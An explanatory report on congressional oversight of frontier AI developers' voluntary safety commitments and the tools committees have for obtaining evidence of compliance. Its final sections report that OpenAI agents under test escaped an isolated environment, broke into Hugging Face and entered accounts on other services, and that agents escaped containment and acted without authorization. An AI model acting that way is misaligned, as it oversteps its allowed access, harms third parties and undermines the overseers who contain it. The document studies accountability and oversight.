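# Congressional oversight of voluntary AI safety commitments and compelled information sharing

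## What developers have promised and who can check it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have made a series of public promises about how they will test those models, guard them against theft and report on their risks. No U.S. federal statute requires these promises, so they are usually called voluntary commitments.

Congressional oversight is Congress's review, mostly through its committees, of how the executive branch carries out the law and how private companies behave in fields where Congress might legislate. Voluntary commitments are hard to oversee because a committee has no statute to measure the company against. It has to work out what the company promised, obtain evidence of what the company did, and compel that evidence if the company refuses. The President can seek the same kind of information through the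 Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the President direct and question private industry for the national defense.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is a model at or near the limit of what current AI can do. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, uses the term for general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model with or without the developer's safeguards. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards.

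Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten (10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros). It appeals to lawmakers as a yardstick because it is a single number that developers can count, but it becomes outdated. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules tied to a model's characteristics can fall behind quickly, partly because capability now also comes from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it. The paper proposes that statutes cover large developers as companies instead.

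### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies made the first set of promises at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. The first is to "red-team" models, which means deliberately attacking them to find out what harm they can do, using both company staff and independent experts. It mentions biological and chemical weapons, hacking, control of physical systems and self-replication. The preamble puts testing before release, but the numbered commitment covers "all major public releases" and sets no deadline for finishing the tests.

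The companies were more concrete about model weights. They promised to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it, and to run a program to detect insider threats. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety tests, though they could withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The other commitments cover sharing information, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, marking AI-generated sound and images, researching societal risks, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

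Where the July text refers to particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier, so a company whose new model equaled its rivals' best could argue that the commitments did not apply to it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that when the second group signed, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own previous best.

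The commitments included no mechanism for monitoring compliance. Wang and colleagues, who gave the sixteen companies an average score of 53% based on public evidence, call this a key design flaw. A year after the first signing, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) reported more red-teaming and watermarking but no meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani, who later helped score the companies, told the magazine it was unclear whether they would have taken the same steps without the commitments. Inflection, whose founder had by then left for Microsoft, declined to comment.

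*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a client note from the law firm DWT, said the commitments provided "some measure of accountability" and suggested that they might serve as a framework for later government action. The latter suggestion has held up well, since the Seoul signatories restated all eight commitments as best practice the following year. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues take effect, and no such federal regulations have taken effect.

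### Seoul and the companies' own safety frameworks

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, including nine of the White House signers. The other seven were xAI and six firms from outside the United States: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organizations joined later, according to a February 2025 update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

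The companies' main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit in France. A safety framework is a company policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and protections. Each company would set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, assess its models against them before deployment and, as appropriate, during training, and state in advance what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The text also calls for robust security around unreleased weights, and for outside evaluation only "as appropriate".

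The signatories promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted actors, including their home governments, again "as appropriate". For an American company, the home government is the U.S. government, and the text does not distinguish between the executive branch and Congress. A congressional committee can therefore cite the passage in a letter, though "as appropriate" leaves the company a good deal of discretion.

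The Seoul text does not designate a verifier either. Companies commit to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing whether they follow their frameworks, so a company may answer that none are.

The resulting frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will withhold it until certain protections are in place. The developer writes the policy, runs or commissions the tests, judges whether the model has reached the threshold, and can revise the policy afterwards. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) acknowledged that these commitments were often vague and thinly justified. But he argued that AI risk management was too young for rigor, and that companies would learn faster by adopting rough policies and improving them than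 by waiting for the research to mature. That is a reasonable defense of the frameworks as a way of learning, but they are harder to use for holding a company to account when the company can change its commitments before anyone checks whether it has kept them.

### The accord of September 2026

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, which President Trump signed with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the two earlier sets of commitments.

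IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reproduces much of the one-page document. Each company would run internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator would check them again. An independent committee of the board would receive both sets of reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems found. None of these four layers covers the protection of model weights or public reporting. Separately, a June 2026 executive order provides for a month of early government access to advanced models for pre-release review, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

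Unlike the earlier texts, the accord provides for an outside checker. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it includes no qualifications or independence standards for the auditor, no testing methods, no duty to publish the results, no federal agency to supervise and no penalty. An auditor whom the company hires and pays can still do honest work, but outsiders would have to take the company's word for the outcome. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that evaluators already face an imbalance of power and potential conflicts of interest. California has begun to fill part of the gap with 2026 laws that provide for state-designated verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors.

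Deadlines followed on December 3, when, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date. These deadlines may be more useful to an overseer than the accord itself, because they raise yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had an auditor under contract on December 31.

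### Why a voluntary promise can matter in law

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may still face legal consequences. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, so a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may face action from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), even if no law required the safeguard. Securities law similarly lets a company stay silent about many things but bars it from misleading investors about something material. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the FTC, the Securities and Exchange Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs as increasingly aggressive in investigating alleged harms from AI.

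How useful a promise is to anyone checking it depends on its wording. A promise to "invest in cybersecurity" is nearly impossible to break. If a developer promises to limit access to the model weights to people who need it for their work, it can break that promise on a particular day, and an access log might be evidence of the breach.

Keeping a promise can also carry legal risk. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Legislators can make promises legally binding. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to codify the accord's steps over time, and several states have passed laws on transparency plans and incident reports, with Illinois also covering safety audits.

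### Kept, adequate, safe

Public debate about these commitments tends to conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the company kept its promise, whether the promise was any good, and whether the model is safe.

Suppose a developer promises outside testing before release. It hires a specialist firm, gives it the model for a week, and receives a report that finds no serious danger in biology. The contract, the dates and the report would show whether the developer kept its promise, but the public record alone may not. Wang and colleagues note that a company could satisfy a commitment without publishing any evidence of it, so a company that scores low on public documents may still have kept its commitment.

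Judging whether a week was enough, and whether the promise should have covered hacking as well as biology, requires a standard from outside the promise, and experts disagree about what that standard should be. Karnofsky thinks critics should ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists and eventually resolves the open questions, rather than fault it for lack of rigor. A committee that thinks current risks are already severe may not want to be that patient.

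It is even harder to check whether a model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is difficult to learn much from test results about settings other than the ones tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results get noisier as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to several AI agents acting together. The developer in the example could have kept a sensible promise and still released a dangerous model, and a company can miss a reporting deadline for a model that harms no one. The accord's auditors will not remove this difficulty, because they assess whether a company's controls work as intended, and a control can do so and still miss a danger that nobody thought to monitor.

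### Congress, its committees and the President

The Constitution has no clause on oversight, but the courts treat the power to investigate as part of the power to legislate. Congress may therefore demand information for its own work, such as writing laws or deciding how to spend money.

No single committee has jurisdiction over all of AI, because House and Senate rules divide jurisdiction by subject and AI involves several subjects. The Senate Commerce Committee covers interstate commerce, science and technical standards. Its *AI've Got a Plan* (2026) is the printed record of a September 2025 subcommittee hearing on the administration's AI plan. In the House, Energy and Commerce handles commerce and consumer protection, while the Science Committee oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology. That institute includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which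 tests models by agreement with their developers. Senate Banking and House Financial Services oversee defense production, including the Defense Production Act (DPA). The armed services and intelligence committees can claim jurisdiction over anything that bears on national security.

Congressional oversight of AI can come from unexpected committees. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senator Josh Hawley chose a Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management for his inquiry into OpenAI's role in the July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

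Some members of Congress want one body with a clear mandate. Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu have pushed for a House select committee on AI with subpoena power. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker in January 2027 after the Democrats' election victory, had not ruled it out as of October. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee with the House, but he then lost the contest for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on it. House members from both parties have also launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which may well make them better informed, but as an informal group it cannot issue subpoenas.

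Committees cannot use the Defense Production Act (DPA) either. Congress wrote it and can amend it or let it lapse, but its powers belong to the President, including the section 705 power to demand information, records and testimony from companies. A committee that wants the same material has to ask the company on its own authority, or ask the executive branch to share what it has collected.

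## How to turn a promise into a question that evidence can answer

If a committee asks a company whether it develops AI responsibly, the company will answer yes. To learn more, the committee has to ask about a specific act that would leave a record. The 2023 White House promise on model weights can illustrate how to turn a promise into such a question.

### From promise to document

The first step is to save the promise with its date. Companies revise their policies, and Wang and colleagues found that they often remove documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep. Anthropic's policy page is more helpful than most because it lists every version of its safety framework since 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collects the published policies of many developers in a register called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Even so, a committee should keep its own copy and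 note which version was in force when the company trained or released the model in question.

The next step is to split the promise into single duties. The promise on weights contains three: limiting access to staff who need it, running an insider-threat program, and keeping the weights in a suitably secure environment. A company could do two of these and neglect the third, and a general question about "weight security" would not reveal the gap.

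The next step is to write down what would show that the company kept or broke each duty, ideally before looking at any evidence. For example, the company kept the access duty in a given month if everyone who could reach the weights held a role on its approved list, and broke it otherwise. Wang and colleagues refined their criteria while scoring, which is understandable in a first study, but a committee that did the same would be accused of unfairly changing its standards partway through.

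The next step is to name the document that would settle the matter, which here is the access log together with the list of approved roles. A request for one log covering one month is hard to misunderstand, while a request for "all documents about security" is likely to bring either a refusal or more paper than the staff can review. Some companies' policies provide for documents that a committee can request by name. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for quarterly updates to the board on staff reports of noncompliance, and for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures.

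Finally, rank the evidence. The table runs roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | The company's official position, which later evidence may contradict | The company chooses what to mention |
| Internal record made at the time | Who did what, and when | The company holds the record and may hand over only part of it |
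| Outside test | Whether a safeguard worked when someone else tried it | The tester sees only what its access, time and methods allow |
| Sworn testimony | Who knew what, and why the records have gaps | The witness may be mistaken, poorly informed or careful to answer narrowly |

Which evidence is strongest depends on the duty. To establish whether a test finished before the release date, a timestamped log is better evidence than an executive's sworn recollection eight months later. An oath makes lying a crime, but the witness may never have known when the test finished. Testimony is most useful when the questioner already has the records and can ask about them.

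### Wording that resists checking

Vague verbs are the most common obstacle. The companies that signed the White House commitments agreed to "work toward" information sharing and to "commit generally" to empowering safety teams and protecting children. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even where a company's other behavior contradicted them. For example, they gave Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. This scoring is lenient, but the wording of the commitments gives a scorer little basis for being stricter.

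No one can show that a company is late on a promise that has no deadline. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic said it expected the most dangerous category of weapons capability to require protections called ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4; higher numbers mean stricter protections), but it left the details to "a future update". By contrast, Anthropic had set a three-month interval for its evaluations, and in October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round three days late. It also extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed testing. That reason is plausible, and the delay probably harmed no one. But companies that make precise commitments will sometimes have to admit breaking them, which gives them an incentive to keep their commitments vague.

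Safety frameworks pose a further difficulty because someone has to decide whether the "if" in an if-then commitment has happened. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, but conceded that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. On biological weapons, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests available, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Access logs can't resolve questions like these, but a committee can still ask who made the decision, what evidence they had, and whether anyone inside the company disagreed.

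Companies can also rewrite a promise before it binds them. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic committed in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped a commitment of this kind in March 2025, saying that capability thresholds don't come grouped in neat levels, and switched on its ASL-3 protections in May. By then it had described capabilities that would call for ASL-4 but had not specified the protections. A checker could argue that this breached the 2023 text, but not the March 2025 text. Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

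### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The largest rewrite so far came on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of the same policy. Until then, Anthropic had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge and divided the policy into measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone.

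Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It would then wait until its own protections were as good as theirs. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, and it acknowledges that it often won't know enough.

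Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cited ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security standards that no company can meet alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that halting training "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

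Holden Karnofsky, who defended rough early frameworks in 2024 before joining Anthropic full-time, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he added a less familiar argument, that the old pledge distorted the company's assessment of its own models. Finding that a model had crossed a high threshold would have required protections that Anthropic could not build in time, so the staff assessing the model had a reason to find that it had not. This should worry anyone who hopes to rely on strict voluntary promises, because the company that must act when a condition is met also judges whether it has been met.

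Critics responded mostly to the loss of trust. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many well-informed outsiders considered the change a broken commitment, and that some now thought such commitments worthless. People disagree about whether the old pledge was ever firm. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. In the 2023 version it covered only an "extreme emergency". A later version let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One commenter on the same post objected that Anthropic employees had not described the pledge in conversation as conditional on competitors.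 Private conversations are weak evidence, but the footnote is a good reason to save the whole document, not just its opening sentence.

Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return. Even so, they came to see the change more favorably than they had at first, because they think a company should be honest about its constraints rather than maintain a promise it would not carry out. Chris Painter of METR was more pessimistic about the change. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models.

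The rewrite is a mixed result for someone checking compliance. The pledge to pause was the most important promise, but it would have been hard to test while the higher protections remained undefined. In its place, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals. One goal, due by January 1, 2027, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on October 6, 2026, and describes how it compared its system with bounties run between April and September. That goal has a date, a test and a report that a committee could request. However, Anthropic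 set the goal, ran the comparison and declared success itself, and it does not regard the roadmap's goals as hard commitments.

Outside review is limited too. Version 3.0 requires it only when a Risk Report covers a model above the very high capability bar and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. Anthropic judges whether both conditions are met. Since late April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review.

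A committee looking into a rewritten promise should ask whether the company complied with the text in force at the time, and separately whether it changed the text to avoid a breach. The published versions help answer the first question, but the second requires internal records. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes and the board approves them, so their records are a likely place to look. Dates matter because Anthropic issued four versions between February and May 2026 alone. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report, stated that the company had activated part of the policy. Anyone assessing that claim would first have to find out which part, and under which version.

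### Studies that score the companies

Outsiders have tried to check many companies this way at once. Wang and colleagues produced the most thorough study of the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all sixteen signers, which gave 480 scores. A company earned a point if material it had released by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team then settled the rest. Much of the disagreement probably came from the wording of the promises, which the researchers name as a core source.

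OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, and Amazon and Meta at 67% each. IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50% each, and Cohere 43%. Most of the others scored just below 40%, and Apple, the latest to sign, came last at 13%. The first seven signers averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

The scores varied even more by commitment:

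| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score overstates the companies' performance, because half of them made no audio or image models and received the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. There are two figures for weight security because the study gives Palantir zero on this commitment in one place and full marks in another. That three-point difference also explains why Palantir's overall score appears as both 37% and 47%. The general finding holds either way, since at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero on weight security.

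A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it, since only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. It might have had a good reason for silence, because a detailed account of how it guards its weights could help a thief. Similarly, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments, for agreements giving the U.S. AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to their models, but other companies may have shared information confidentially.

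The method can also give companies too much credit. The researchers used only what companies disclosed about themselves, leaving out press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so a company could earn a point by describing a practice that it carried out badly. They did reject some claims. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as fulfilling the promise to reward outsiders, but received no point because it did not specify that the program covered its AI systems. Still, the study is better at measuring how well companies document their promises than how well they keep them. The gap between early and late signers may partly reflect differences in documentation, although the researchers suspect that the early signers' practices really were closer to the commitments.

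Work on the Seoul commitments has concentrated on whether companies published a safety framework and how good it was. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twenty companies that had agreed to publish one and twelve that had done so. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found soon after the February 2025 deadline that most of the original sixteen signers, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. That standard is demanding, because a company could publish a framework and still fail if it was incomplete.

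Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the text of twelve frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of their shortfall by copying one another. Because the grades cover only the text, they don't show whether companies follow their frameworks, and the researchers found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell.

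### A worked example

An invented example shows how much a score depends on the evidence the scorer accepts. Suppose a developer, Larkfield AI, promises to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release, with help from outside experts, and to act on the results and publish them. A committee splits this promise into five duties. It gives each duty 2 points if the evidence shows full compliance, 1 if it shows partial compliance, and 0 if nothing shows compliance.

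Larkfield releases a model on June 10. In a blog post, the company claims that it completed all its tests before the release, that they covered biology, hacking and self-replication, and that its safety chief reviewed the results before approving the release. The committee also has the system card, the contract with an outside testing firm, and that firm's report, dated June 6.

| Duty | Accepting company statements | Accepting only documents | What the documents show |
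|---|---|---|---|
| Finish testing before release | 2 | 1 | The outside tests ended in time, but Larkfield's own tests have no dated record |
| Cover biology, hacking and self-replication | 2 | 1 | The firm tested biology and hacking only |
| Use outside experts | 2 | 2 | The contract and report confirm it |
| Review the results before approving release | 2 | 0 | No minutes or signed approval |
| Publish the results | 1 | 1 | The system card gives the biology results only |
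| **Total out of 10** | **9** | **5** | |

Larkfield scores 90% if the committee accepts the company's statements and 50% if it requires proof. The four missing points come from three missing records, not from evidence of a breach. The committee can now request those records: a dated log of the company's own tests, the results of any self-replication tests, and the safety chief's approval.

Suppose Larkfield then produces the approval and it is dated June 12, two days after the release. The score for that duty is still 0, but the committee, which had no evidence before, now has good evidence that the company broke its promise and misdescribed what it had done. A scorer should therefore record "not shown" and "shown to be broken" separately, and publish the individual scores along with the total.

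## Asking a company for information it may refuse to give

The committee in the Larkfield example still needs three records. The company decides whether to hand them over unless the committee issues a subpoena, a formal order with legal penalties for refusal. Much of Congress's oversight of frontier developers has depended on companies providing information voluntarily. Any member can request information, but a subpoena needs a committee and usually the support of its majority.

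### Letters, briefings, visits and invitations

The simplest tool for a member of Congress is a letter with questions and a deadline. If the member publishes the letter, any failure to reply becomes public too. Letters work best for narrow questions of fact, since a company can answer a broad question by linking to its blog. Many letters also request documents, because lawyers may write the company's answers months after the events.

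In a staff briefing, company employees explain a subject to committee aides, usually in private. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff on models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic was withholding one of these models from public release at the time, so the aides heard about it before most of the public could use it. Aides can learn a technical subject quickly from a briefing, but the company chooses the speakers, and the only record may be the aides' notes.

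A site visit suits material that a company will show but won't send. Aides could read an access log, or watch staff demonstrate that an unauthorized attempt to copy model weights fails. But they would see only what the company chose to show them, and would need enough expertise to notice what was missing. Invited testimony puts an executive on the public record and lets members follow up immediately on an evasive answer, but the executive can decline the invitation.

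A company that refuses any of these requests faces no legal penalty, but it can lose goodwill, attract bad publicity and give members a reason to issue a subpoena or write a law. The risk depends on who is asking. A company can fairly safely ignore a letter from the minority party until that party wins a majority. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, so members whose letters went unanswered that autumn may be able to compel answers starting in January.

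A misleading answer can be worse than a refusal. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in December 2026, Senator Pete Ricketts reminded Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Huang had told members chip smuggling was not an issue. WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* quotes Ricketts as saying he no longer believed "a single word" from him. Two days earlier, Huang had told House members under oath that he regularly deleted messages, including some with President Trump, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). He promised to keep his messages from then on. A committee should therefore ask a company to preserve its records before asking to see them.

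### When a false answer is a crime

Section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the federal government, generally punishable by up to five years in prison. A statement is material if it could influence the government's decision. The speaker does not have to be under oath, so the law can apply to a letter or a private briefing. Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, pleaded guilty under this section in 2018 for a false written statement to two congressional intelligence committees.

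The section applies less broadly to Congress than to federal agencies. Apart from administrative matters and documents that the law requires people to submit, it covers only an "investigation or review" under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress. It therefore probably covers answers to a subcommittee chair who has opened an investigation, but probably not answers to members who write on their own behalf, however many sign the letter.

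The section also does not require anyone to answer. A company can ignore a question or answer only part of it. Concealing a fact can be a crime, but only if there is a legal duty to disclose it, as the federal appeals court in Washington held in *United States v. Safavian* (2008). A voluntary commitment does not normally create that duty. Honest mistakes are not crimes either. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so a committee that catches a company lying can only refer the case.

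### Employees who come forward

Employees can tell a committee which records exist and what to ask for. In September 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its AI agents had escaped containment and acted without authorization. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) drew on an OpenAI staffer's remark to Time that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company.

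Other disclosures are harder for a committee to use. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that same week and said that both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). He may be right, but a committee can't request a document based on a general judgment. The date of a meeting or the title of a report would help more.

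Federal law protects some employees who speak to Congress. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, bars publicly traded companies from punishing employees who report suspected securities fraud to a member of Congress. But whistleblower laws often protect only reports of illegal conduct, and a company that breaks a voluntary commitment may not have broken any law.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. The protection is for employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem but has no responsibility for safety may not be covered.

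The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would protect a wider group of workers nationally, including when they report to Congress. The provision that matters most for voluntary commitments would protect workers who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company has broken no law. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took too long, sue in federal court. Employers could not use a contract to make workers give up these rights.

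A contract may keep a former employee silent for fear of losing money. In 2024, OpenAI faced criticism for exit agreements that barred departing staff from disparaging the company and put their vested equity at risk. That July, five senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about its safety and employment practices, as CryptoSlate's *US lawmakers demand clarity on OpenAI safety practices in joint letter* reported.

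### New promises instead of evidence about old ones

Some congressional letters ask companies for commitments rather than evidence. In December 2025, after reports that chatbots had encouraged children to harm themselves, Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, James Lankford and Chris Coons wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Luka, Character.AI and xAI seeking 11 commitments on chatbot safety and disclosure. *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), from Senator Britt's office, says these include timely, consistent disclosures when companies release models and long-term research into chatbots' effects on users' emotional wellbeing.

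Five of the eight companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish a report on each significant new model. The senators could have asked those five for a list of the models they had released since then, with the release date of each model and the publication date of its report. Gaps in the list would have shown where a company had not kept its promise. Senators cannot learn about a company's past conduct from a new commitment, which the company can make without checking its files.

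The approach still has some value because a precise promise to four senators from both parties would give a later committee better wording to work with than much of the 2023 text. It is unclear how many of the companies agreed.

Other senators asked what companies were already doing. In September 2025, Josh Hawley demanded documents from technology companies on their chatbot policies (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Cassidy, then chair of the Senate health committee, asked OpenAI whether it had age-verification tools and procedures for tracking harmful events. If a company answers yes to such a question, a document or a former employee could later contradict it.

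### The Hugging Face incident

The largest test of voluntary requests so far began in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI later said the models had also entered accounts on four other services. CNA reported that an internal research model not intended for release had driven most of the activity.

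Altman was due to meet Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, within days, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*. Dozens of civil society groups called for a congressional investigation in Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). State attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI on August 4 to preserve its records. Members of Congress then sent the company a series of requests:

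| Date in 2026 | Who asked | What they wanted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 31 | Reps. Andy Ogles (R) and Delia Ramirez (D), leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee | A briefing | None stated |
| August 10 | Rep. Greg Casar (D) and 28 colleagues | Public release of the logs and answers to 23 questions | August 24 |
| September 2 | Casar | Full answers to the August questions | September 15 |
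| September 9 | Sen. Richard Blumenthal (D) | Answers to seven questions, including whether OpenAI restricted the outside review | September 24 |
| September 9 | Sen. Josh Hawley (R), as a subcommittee chair | Answers to 16 questions, plus documents | October 1 |
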